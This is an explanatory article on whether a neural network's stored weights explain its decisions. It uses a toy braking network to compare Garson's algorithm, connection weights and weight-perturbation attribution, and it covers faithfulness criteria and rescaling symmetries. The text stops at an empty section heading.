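# Learned Weights and Feature Importances as Explanations of Neural Network Decisions

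## What a network's weights are and what an explanation should do

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Such networks classify images, score loan applications, help to drive cars and write text. The weights and the program that applies them determine the output for every possible input. Someone who has the weights, the program and the input therefore has everything that determined a decision, but may still not have an explanation of it.

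Whether a network's weights explain its decisions depends on how they produce an output and on what an explanation should do. Interpretability is the field that studies why AI systems do what they do. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda reports no clear consensus about the field's goals or the kinds of evidence researchers should require.

### From inputs to an output

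The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a nonlinear activation function to the result. The most common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For a unit with inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2 and bias b, the output is ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b).

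Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input features, which are measured quantities such as an applicant's income, and each later layer works on the results of the layer before it. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it controls a car's brakes. Its first input feature, x1, is sensor confidence, from -1 (unreliable) to 1 (fully reliable). Its second, x2, is the closeness of a pedestrian, from -1 (far away) to 1 (very near). The braking network computes

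h1 = ReLU(3·x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)

y = h1 - 3·h2

All its biases are zero. A positive y presses the brake, a negative y releases it, and zero leaves it where it is.

| Confidence x1 | Closeness x2 | h1 | h2 | Braking y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | -2 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confidence acts as a switch for the effect of closeness on braking. When confidence is 1, neither sum inside the ReLUs can fall below zero, so the output is (3·x1 + x2) - 3·(x1 - x2), which simplifies to 4·x2, or four times closeness. When confidence is -1, neither sum can rise above zero, so both hidden units give zero and the output is zero however near the pedestrian is. Between these values, the switch is partly on. At a confidence of 0, for example, a closeness of 0.5 gives a y of 0.5, and a closeness of -0.5 gives a y of -1.5.

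Without the ReLUs, y equals 4·x2 at every level of confidence. The switch disappears even though all six weights are unchanged. In general, networks have activation functions between layers because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without them a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

The braking network's weights are hand-picked to keep the arithmetic short, but ordinarily training sets them. The training procedure feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. Suppose the desired output at (1, 0.5) were 3. The braking network gives 2, so the squared error is 1. The weight on h1 in the last line is 1, and h1 is 3.5 here, so the slope of the squared error with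 respect to that weight is 2·(2 - 3)·3.5 = -7. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 1.07. That change alone raises the output to about 2.25 and lowers the squared error to about 0.57. Real training adjusts all the weights at once and repeats the step over many examples. The basic procedure does not push the weights towards values that a person could interpret.

### Weights stay fixed, activations change

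The 3 and -3 in the network's definition are weights, while the 3.5 and 0.5 in the table's first row are activations. Training determines the weights, also called parameters, which stay the same while the network is in use and can be saved to a file. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, and they change with the input. Computers store both as arrays of numbers, but Nanda calls them "conceptually distinct objects". Biases are also parameters, and people often call them weights too. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, uses the term in this broad sense, defining a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

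The braking network has nine parameters in total, six weights and three zero biases. The hidden values h1 and h2 are activations, so they are not stored in a weights file, but anyone with the file and the input can recompute them.

An attention weight, despite its name, is an activation. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer moves information between tokens by a mechanism called attention, and an attention weight is the amount it moves from one token to another. As Nanda describes the calculation, the network derives from each token a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It multiplies the query of the receiving token with the key of each token it may draw on, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores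 into positive numbers that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A different sentence gives different scores and so different attention weights. Training fixes the matrices that produce the queries and keys, and a saved file holds those matrices, not the attention weights.

### What "why did it decide that?" can mean

Suppose the braking network has just output 2 at (1, 0.5) and somebody asks why. They may want to know what was computed. The full, exact answer is that h1 was 3.5, h2 was 0.5, and 3.5 minus three times 0.5 is 2. For a larger network, this kind of answer would be nearly useless. The 2024 paper *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* argues that without some interpretation, one can only point to the network's entire run from input to output and call that the algorithm. A better answer for the braking network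 is that at full confidence the two confidence terms cancel and leave four times closeness. Deriving this answer takes a step of algebra that is not in the list of weights.

Or they may want to know which inputs made the difference, which requires a comparison. If the pedestrian had been at -0.5, the output would have been -2. If confidence had been -1, the output would have been 0. So both inputs mattered, but how much of the output of 2 to attribute to each depends on the comparison one chooses, and the methods that turn such comparisons into scores give different results.

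The question may also be about what the system favours when considerations conflict. When an unreliable sensor reports a nearby pedestrian, braking risks a needless stop and not braking risks a collision. The braking network outputs 0 in that case. Calling this a preference for avoiding needless stops is a claim about priority, not about the importance of an input.

People differ in which of these questions they need answered. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, shows this for a system that scores loan applications, using a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr devised for explaining brains. The bank teller who types in the data needs to know what goes in and what comes out, down to the format of a date of birth. A back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk. A regulator has to find out whether the system has learned to associate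 a foreign birthplace with risk, and an applicant may want to know that a low income led to the refusal. Of these people, only the engineers who must change the system need to know which variables inside it cause its outputs.

Zednik argues that for several of the others, making a system transparent means looking outside it, at the regularity in the world that it has learned. He illustrates this with a well-known story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Nobody could discover this from a complete list of the network's weights alone; they would have to compare its behaviour with the photographs.

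### How to judge an explanation

Attempts to sort explanations usually start from the distinction between transparency and post hoc explanation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?", while post hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" Post hoc explanations include written justifications, heat maps over an image and lists of similar past cases. Lipton noted that the distinction is not absolute, since some post hoc methods are meant to show what individual parameters do.

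He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The braking network passes this test easily, but GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, is far too large. By the dimensions that Nanda gives, a single weight matrix in one of its 12 layers holds 768 × 3,072 numbers, about 2.4 million. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even the braking network does poorly on this test, because no one has a word for "three times confidence plus closeness". The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution. Simple linear models, which compute a single weighted sum, have that guarantee, but modern deep networks don't.

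Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to step through than a compact network. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

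Post hoc explanations carry a different danger, which is that they can be plausible but misleading. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton warned that someone who tunes explanations to please their audience may end up with such explanations, deliberately or not. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) based their account of explanation quality on the distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously bad one.

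Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness therefore can't be tested by asking people whether an explanation looks right or by checking whether it helps them. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that no explanation simpler than the model would be perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

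It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly. They rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that these proxies can conflict, with different faithfulness criteria ranking the same explanations differently.

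People want explanations to be stable as well as faithful. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines stability as the similarity of explanations when the input, the training data or the training settings change. It estimates stability by running the same explanation method ten times and averaging the correlation between the results. For stored weights, the pressing question is whether the explanation stays similar when someone trains an equally good network again. Stability can conflict with faithfulness, because if the retrained network reaches the same outputs in a different way, a faithful explanation has to change.

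Completeness is harder to define. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, calls an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or logic for its intended use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation frameworks, combines completeness and correctness into a single standard, fidelity, arguing that the two are difficult to assess separately. But an explanation of the braking network can be correct without being complete. "It brakes harder the nearer the pedestrian is" is correct at full confidence but leaves out the switch.

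An explanation must also be understandable, and researchers often use low complexity as a proxy for this, as *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* does. A full list of a network's parameters is complete, but nobody can understand it unless the network is very small, so explanations must trade off completeness against understandability. Practitioners have little to guide them in this trade-off. In the survey that *Position* reports, 44.1% of them said they did not know how to assess the quality of an explanation.

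### The appeal of keeping the weights

A log of a network's weights has several advantages. The numbers are exact. They are complete in the sense that anyone who also has the program and an input can recompute every activation and the output. They are also easy to copy. The 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

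Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, explained that researchers have much better access to artificial networks than neuroscientists have to brains. Neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Their recordings are noisy, cover a limited number of cells, and come from an animal that nobody else can study in quite the same state. Researchers who study artificial networks have every connection and its strength, can repeat a recording on unchanged neurons, and can give a colleague the identical network. Olah thought that with effort one can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights".

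A file of weights also avoids the fault that worried Jacovi and Goldberg, because the weights produced the decision and are not someone's persuasive account of it. But the file doesn't label the 3 in the braking network's first line as related to caution, trust in a sensor, or anything else, so the reader has to interpret it. The simplest interpretation is that a bigger number means a more important input.

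## Reading importance directly from the weights

In a linear model, it is nearly right to treat an input with a larger weight as more important. The model computes a weighted sum, y = b + Σ w_i·x_i, where w_i is the weight of input feature x_i and b is a constant. Raising a feature by one unit changes the output by that feature's weight, whatever the values of the other features. Researchers have tried several methods for extracting equally simple numbers from the weights of a neural network, where one feature's effect can depend on another's.

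### Weights in a linear model

Suppose a lender computes

score = 10 + 0.001·(income in euros) - 2·(missed payments)

The relative sizes of raw weights depend partly on the units of the inputs. The weight on missed payments is 2,000 times the size of the weight on income, but only because one euro is a tiny difference in income. If the lender records income in thousands of euros instead, the income weight grows a thousandfold to 1, and every applicant's score stays the same.

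The usual remedy is to standardise the weights, for example by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies among applicants. If the standard deviations are €15,000 and 1.5 missed payments, a typical difference in income changes the score by 15 points and a typical difference in missed payments changes it by 3. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) mentions another common choice for linear regression, the absolute value of the t-statistic, which is the weight divided by an estimate of its uncertainty.

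Both remedies need data as well as weights. In a town where the standard deviation of income is only €1,000, a typical difference in income would be worth 1 point under the same formula, less than the 3 points for missed payments. So even a linear model's stored weights are not enough to determine which feature is more important.

Standardised weights measure a feature's global importance, across many decisions. A feature's local importance, in a single decision, is its contribution w_i·(x_i - mean of x_i). Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000 and has missed one payment, and another applicant earns €41,000 and has missed five. Income contributes 0.001·1,000 = 1 point to the second applicant's score, and missed payments contribute -2·4 = -8 points. The average applicant scores 48, so this applicant scores 48 + 1 - 8 = 41. Missed payments account for the below-average score, although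 income is the more important feature across all applicants.

This calculation uses the mean as the baseline, the reference input to which one compares the actual input. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give the local contribution as w_i·x_i, which amounts to a baseline of zero. With that formula, income contributes 41 points and missed payments -10, so income seems to dominate. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the applicant with an average applicant, and the second with someone who has no income and no missed payments.

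Strongly correlated features make weights harder to interpret, even after standardising. For such features, *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) describes separate measures that count both a feature's direct effect and its combined effects with other features.

### Garson's algorithm

Once a model has a hidden layer, an input no longer has a single weight. In the braking network, confidence has a weight of 3 into h1 and 1 into h2, while closeness has weights of 1 and -1. Both inputs range from -1 to 1, so differences in units don't affect the comparison. The crudest score adds up the absolute values of each input's weights, which gives 4 for confidence and 2 for closeness. But *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that a large weight into a hidden unit matters little if the unit's outgoing weight is small.

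Garson's algorithm, which appeared in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991, takes the later weights into account. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, set out its formula. If w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j is the weight from hidden unit j to the output, the score of input i is

G_i = Σ_j |v_j|·|w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|

where k runs over all the inputs. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into percentages. In other words, the algorithm gives each hidden unit an importance equal to the size of its output weight, then splits that importance among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights.

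In the braking network, h1 has an importance of 1. Confidence gets 0.75 of this and closeness gets 0.25, because their weights into h1 are 3 and 1. h2 has an importance of 3, and each input gets 1.5 because their weights into h2 are equal in size. The totals are 2.25 for confidence and 1.75 for closeness, or 56% and 44%.

It is unclear what total these percentages are shares of. At full confidence the output is four times closeness, and at a confidence of -1 it is zero, but neither fact corresponds to a split of 56 to 44. The algorithm also discards all signs, so the result cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output, as the manual for a widely used implementation notes (Beck, in *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*).

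Discarding the signs of the weights can hide the most informative part of a network. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* describes a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar chemicals in a mixture from two electric currents, one associated with each chemical. For the first chemical, Garson's method ranks that chemical's own current as the more important input, a reassuring but unsurprising result. The weights printed in the paper show that, in each of the first three hidden units, the product of the weights along the path from input to output is positive for the chemical's own current and negative for the other current (about 0.41 and -0.64 in the first unit). This suggests that the network corrects for the second chemical by subtracting, which Garson's percentages don't show.

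Published versions of the algorithm also differ. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the formula above. But in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which predicts radon levels in an underground laboratory, |v_j| appears in both the numerator and denominator of each hidden unit's fraction, so it cancels and the hidden-to-output weights have no effect on the result. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) prints an equivalent formula. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* cancels |v_j| explicitly and presents the shorter formula as a simplification.

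On the braking network, the shorter formula gives confidence 62.5% and closeness 37.5%. The two formulas' results can differ far more than this. For example, a network might have two hidden units, one that takes only income as its input and has an output weight of 1, and another that takes only shoe size and has an output weight of 0.001. The formula with output weights gives income 99.9% of the importance, while the formula without them gives income and shoe size 50% each, although shoe size may have almost no effect on the output.

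### Connection weights and the missing switch

The connection weights method keeps the signs. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, recommended it over Garson's algorithm. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products:

C_i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j

For confidence, the path through h1 gives 3·1 = 3 and the path through h2 gives 1·(-3) = -3, so the score is 0. For closeness, the paths give 1·1 = 1 and (-1)·(-3) = 3, so the score is 4. Garson's algorithm rates confidence as more important than closeness, but the connection weights method, using the same six weights, gives confidence no importance.

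Mendez and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation functions, the connection weights are exactly the coefficients of the equivalent linear model. Without its ReLUs, the braking network would compute 0·x1 + 4·x2, and the zero for x1 would be correct. The method always describes this linear version because, as Koenen and Wright note, it ignores every activation function and bias.

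The real network behaves like the linear version when both hidden units are active, meaning that the sums inside their ReLUs are positive. Both are active at full confidence. At a confidence of -1, neither is active and closeness has no effect, but its score is still 4. Multiplying the scores by the inputs, as Koenen and Wright suggest for explaining single decisions, exposes the error. For a trusted sensor and a nearby pedestrian, (1, 0.5), the contributions are 0 and 2, which correctly add up to the output of 2. For an untrusted sensor and the same pedestrian, (-1, 0.5), the contributions are still 0 and 2, but the output is 0.

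R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* treats the cancelling of positive and negative paths as an advantage over Garson's algorithm. It is an advantage when both paths are active together, but in the braking network sometimes only one is active, and confidence then has a large effect on braking. At a confidence of 0 and a closeness of 0.5, only h1 is active, and a small rise in confidence increases braking by three times the size of that rise. If closeness is -0.5 instead, only h2 is active, and the same rise reduces braking by the same amount.

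Biases determine when a hidden unit becomes active, so changing them can greatly alter a network's output without affecting anything these methods measure. The table shows three networks with the same six weights and therefore the same scores.

| Bias of h1 and h2 | Bias of the output | What the network computes | Garson (confidence, closeness) | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The braking network, with its switch | 56%, 44% | 0, 4 |
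| 4 | 8 | Always four times closeness | 56%, 44% | 0, 4 |
| -5 | 0 | Always zero | 56%, 44% | 0, 4 |

Both units stay active over the whole range of inputs when the hidden biases are 4, and the connection weights give the importance of the inputs exactly. Neither unit is ever active when the biases are -5, so the network never applies the brake.

Mak and Blanning had identified part of this problem in 1998. They noted that Garson's measure and an earlier signed measure by Yoon and colleagues, which also summed path products, both omitted the rate at which a hidden unit's output changes with its input. They proposed multiplying each path product by that rate, averaged over the training examples. A ReLU's rate is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the average is the fraction of examples on which the unit is active. If the braking network's inputs are spread evenly over their range,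 each hidden unit is active half the time, and the scores become 0 and 2. Confidence still scores zero because the cases where it increases braking cancel those where it reduces braking.

Mak and Blanning tried the measures on a network trained on the judgments of 36 business students about whether a firm should launch a new product. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and three hidden units. All three weight-based measures ranked the firm's position in its industry as the most important input. Two standard statistical methods and a pattern classification method, applied to the same data, ranked expected growth in demand first. Mak and Blanning wrote that the reasons for the differences were unclear. They also could not tell which ranking was right, because nobody knew the true importance of each input.

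### The 2004 comparison

Olden, Joy and Death designed their study to address that difficulty. A 2003 review in the journal *Ecological Modelling* had compared eight ways of measuring the importance of a network's inputs, including the profile method, which moves one input from its minimum to its maximum while holding the others at fixed values. But the review used a real ecological dataset, so it could show where the methods disagreed but not which was accurate.

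Olden and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation instead. They generated artificial data from numerical relationships they had defined, so they knew the correct ranking of the inputs. They compared this ranking with those from connection weights, Garson's algorithm and other methods common in ecology. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the other methods identified the first few important inputs or none. Garson's algorithm, the most popular method in the ecological literature, did worst.

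This is good evidence against Garson's algorithm, which failed even where a definite ranking existed. It supports the connection weights method less strongly, because a simulation can support a method only for the kinds of relationship built into it. This kind of test needs each input to have one true rank, and inputs in data generated by the braking network would not have one because of the switch.

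Connection weights work best when the network behaves most like a linear model. The example dataset that comes with Beck's software suits them because its outputs are linear combinations of its inputs. Mendez and colleagues compared connection weights with the coefficients of a standard linear method on measurements of chemicals in biological samples, and both identified similar sets of significant chemicals. This agreement is encouraging, but it would also occur if the network had learned a nearly linear relationship, in which case the linear method would have been enough.

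Simulations like this one also compare the scores with the rule that generated the data, which can differ from what each network has learned. Kingston, Maier and Lambert warned in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that chance correlations in the data often lead networks to learn the wrong relationship. A faithful score for such a network should disagree with the true ranking, but the simulation would count that disagreement as an error by the scoring method.

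### Garson's algorithm in 2026

Researchers still use Garson's algorithm. Beck's software, which offers both that algorithm and connection weights, had 4,867 monthly downloads according to RDocumentation's *NeuralNetTools* (2022). *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (Hu, Song and Peng, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* in April 2026, applied Garson's algorithm to 10,885 questionnaires from the Chinese city of Wuhan. Residents had rated their own happiness and 54 aspects of their surroundings, grouped into eight categories. The researchers trained a network to predict happiness from the other ratings, then used the algorithm to find out which ratings mattered. A category called "healthy and comfortable" came first with 25.6%, followed by safety with 17.7%.

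The study reports that these two categories together explain 43.267% of the model's variance. But Garson percentages are shares of a total computed from the sizes of weights, not from variance. The study's printed formula also omits the hidden-to-output weights, although the accompanying text describes a calculation that runs through to the output.

The category ranking also tends to favor categories with more questions, because a category's percentage is the sum of its questions' percentages. For example, the seven figures for ecological habitability add up to exactly its total of 11.657%. If all 54 questions were equally important, safety, which has nine of them, would get 16.7%. Its actual figure is only one percentage point higher.

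Hu and colleagues drew policy advice from the percentages. Because population density, open space and access to parks scored higher than air quality, noise and water pollution, they concluded that land-use planning and park development were the most effective ways to improve how residents perceive the city's ecological quality. Their network predicted happiness better than the conventional models they compared it with, reducing the average error by 22%, but a formula applied to an accurate network's weights can still misdescribe the network. Even a perfect description of the network would not show how building more parks in the city would affect residents' happiness.

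R Documentation advises reading only the signs and relative sizes of connection weight scores within one network, and not comparing scores between networks. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants to track the scores as a network is retrained over the years.

### Why path products break down with depth

The connection weights method extends easily to more layers. One works backwards from the output, scoring each unit by multiplying each score in the layer above by the connecting weight and adding the results. The inputs' final scores are the coefficients that would remain if every activation function were removed from the network. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applied the method across several layers of a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to estimate which genes' activity mattered for blood pressure. The study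 calls the method reliable but notes that no measure of importance in neural networks is a gold standard.

Garson's algorithm extends less naturally to networks with more than one hidden layer. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* adapted it to networks with two hidden layers, but the adapted version still could not show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. According to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, a 1997 method by Gedeon for deeper networks considers only the weights between the inputs and the first two hidden layers, for simplicity and speed, but can still be slow in large networks.

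*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* argues that measures of this kind are unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the unit is inactive. A path carries a signal only if every hidden unit along it is active, but connection-weight measures count every path as if it always did. The problem grows with each layer. If each unit were active for half of all inputs, independently of the others, a path through one hidden layer would carry a signal for half of all inputs, a path through two for a quarter, and a path through ten for about one in a thousand. Real units are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

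Some paths through a network can never affect its output. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(x), and a unit in the next layer multiplies the result by -1 and applies another ReLU. The first unit's output is never negative, so the second unit always outputs zero. The method still multiplies the weights along this path (1, -1 and the weight leading to the output) and adds the product to the score of x.

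The number of paths also grows. A small image classifier with hidden layers of 400 and 100 units has 40,000 paths from each pixel to each output. Different paths are open for different images, so a sum over all of them may not describe the network's behaviour on any image.

### Perturbing weights instead of inputs

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026) propose another use of the weights in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*. They start from the observation that first-layer weights can be read as pictures. In a network trained to recognise printed digits, they arranged the weights into each first-layer unit as an image. Many of the images showed recognisable digits, while others showed more abstract patterns or none. They caution that such pictures do not directly reveal how much each pixel contributes to an output.

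Many existing methods measure contributions by occlusion, which means replacing part of the input with a neutral value and recording how the output changes. That value is hard to choose. A black patch may itself add information, and the patched image may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou leave the input alone. They take all the weights that lead out of one input feature and reset them to the values they had before training, while keeping the rest of the trained network. The feature's score is the resulting change in the output:

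R_i(x) = f(x) - f(x, with the weights of feature i reset)

Here f is the trained network. The formula is for the output under study, and the method reverses its sign for the other outputs. This method is called XWP, for explainable weight perturbation. A second version, XWPc, resets the weights of every feature except the one of interest.

Unlike path products, XWP runs the network on an actual input, with its ReLUs and biases in place, so it can detect the switch in the braking network. That network's weights are hand-picked, so its untrained values must be chosen too; suppose they were all zero. For a trusted sensor and a nearby pedestrian, (1, 0.5), the output is 2. Resetting the confidence weights leaves h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, so the output falls to 0.5, giving confidence a score of 1.5. Resetting the closeness weights gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, so the output falls to 0, giving closeness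 a score of 2. For an untrusted sensor, (-1, 0.5), closeness scores 0 and confidence scores -0.5, because low confidence prevents braking.

If the starting weights are zero, though, this method is equivalent to occlusion, because a weight of zero has the same effect as an input of zero. Training usually starts from small random weights, so the two methods should often give similar results. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou observed in their own images that XWP scores in many cases strongly resembled occlusion scores.

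The second version is harder to interpret. It is meant to measure what a feature contributes by itself, but under the printed formula, a feature that could produce the whole output alone would score zero, because resetting all the others would change nothing. In a network with two inputs, the formula gives each input the XWP score of the other.

The experiments used networks with 784 inputs (one for each pixel), hidden layers of 400 and 100 units, and ten outputs. The datasets were TMNIST, with 29,900 images of digits in various typefaces, and Fashion-MNIST, with 70,000 images of clothing. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou compared their two versions with five established methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which derive their scores from the network's behaviour. The first test, average drop, measures how much the network's confidence falls after masking the 20% of the image that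 a method rates most important, so higher is better. The second, deletion, removes pixels in order of rated importance and measures the area under the network's confidence curve, so lower is better.

| Method | Digits: average drop | Digits: deletion | Clothing: average drop | Clothing: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.636 | 0.489 |
| SHAP | 0.357 | 0.095 | 0.633 | 0.491 |
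| RISE | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.622 | 0.564 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.157 | 0.661 | 0.461 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.285 | 0.203 | 0.645 | 0.551 |
| XWP | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.647 | 0.473 |
| XWPc | 0.352 | 0.162 | 0.655 | 0.524 |

SHAP did best on the digits and Integrated Gradients did best on the clothing. The new methods came close, with XWPc second in average drop on both datasets and XWP second in deletion on the clothing. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou say their methods are more stable across evaluations, but the results support this only weakly, since XWP came sixth of seven in average drop on the digits and XWPc came fifth in deletion on both datasets.

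Both tests remove pixels, so they rely on the kind of altered image that the method was meant to avoid. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing a neutral value is less of a problem for such simple images. The experiments therefore show that weight perturbation can compete with established methods, but they don't yet show that it solves the problem it was designed to solve.

Resetting weights removes the need to choose a neutral input value, but it makes the scores depend on the random starting weights. If the braking network's confidence weights had started at 0.5 into h1 and -0.5 into h2, resetting them for the input (1, 0.5) would give an output of 1, so confidence would score 1 instead of 1.5. If they had started at -0.5 and 0.5, the output would be 0 and confidence would score 2. The trained network is identical in all three cases, and a file of its trained weights does not contain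 the starting values.

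## Equally good networks with different weights

The result of training also depends on the random starting weights, so a network retrained from a different start will usually perform about as well as before but have different weights. Some of these differences have no effect on the outputs, while others change how the network uses its inputs. A measure of importance should stay the same when the weights change in ways that don't affect the outputs.

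### Rewriting a network without changing its outputs

The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Listing h2 before h1 changes the braking network's file but not its outputs. The image classifier from the weight perturbation experiments, with hidden layers of 400 and 100 units, has 400! × 100! equivalent orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method add scores over all the hidden units, so the order doesn't affect their results.

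Rescaling does affect one of them. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists it, along with reordering, as a well-known operation that preserves a network's function. It relies on the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by the same number: ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Doing this to h2 in the braking network gives

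h2 = ReLU(10·x1 - 10·x2)

y = h1 - 0.3·h2

At (1, 0.5), h2 is now 5 instead of 0.5, but 3.5 - 0.3·5 is still 2. The network's output stays the same for every input, but Garson's score for confidence rises from 56% to 69%.

| Incoming weights of h2 multiplied by | Outgoing weight of h2 | Garson (confidence, closeness) | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -30 | 51%, 49% | 0, 4 |
| 1 | -3 | 56%, 44% | 0, 4 |
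| 10 | -0.3 | 69%, 31% | 0, 4 |
| 100 | -0.03 | 74%, 26% | 0, 4 |

Rescaling can make a unit's outgoing weight, and therefore its importance in Garson's algorithm, as large or small as we like. In the braking network, rescaling can give confidence any score between 50% and 75%. In other networks, it can completely reverse the scores. Income had 99.9% of the importance in the earlier example, but multiplying the shoe-size unit's outgoing weight by a million and dividing its incoming weight by a million gives shoe size 99.9% instead.

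Connection weights pass this test because multiplying the weights into h2 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the product along each path unchanged. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves that path products stay the same under rescaling at any depth. The shorter version of Garson's formula, which omits the outgoing weights, also passes this test but fails another. Replacing h2 with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of -1.5, leaves every output unchanged but lowers the score for confidence from 62.5% to 58%.

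*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) credits a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues with the general requirement, called "implementation invariance", that networks computing the same function should get identical attributions. A score that fails this test partly measures how the function happens to be implemented. Passing doesn't guarantee that a score is correct, since connection weights pass and still give confidence no importance.

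One could repair Garson's algorithm by fixing a standard scale for the weights before applying it, but the result would then depend on the choice of scale. Scaling each unit so that the sizes of its incoming weights add up to 1 gives confidence 60% of the importance, while scaling so that the largest incoming weight is 1 gives it 62.5%.

For almost all ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling the hidden units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the network's outputs or its number of units. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), the exceptions are special cases in which some of the units combine into a single linear function. The braking network isn't one of them, so someone who knew its output for every possible input could work out its weights, apart from the order and scale of the hidden units. *Symmetry in Neural Network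 Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that deeper networks can have further, hidden symmetries. In practice, training examples cover only some of the possible inputs, so networks can fit the examples equally well but behave differently on other inputs.

### Correlated inputs

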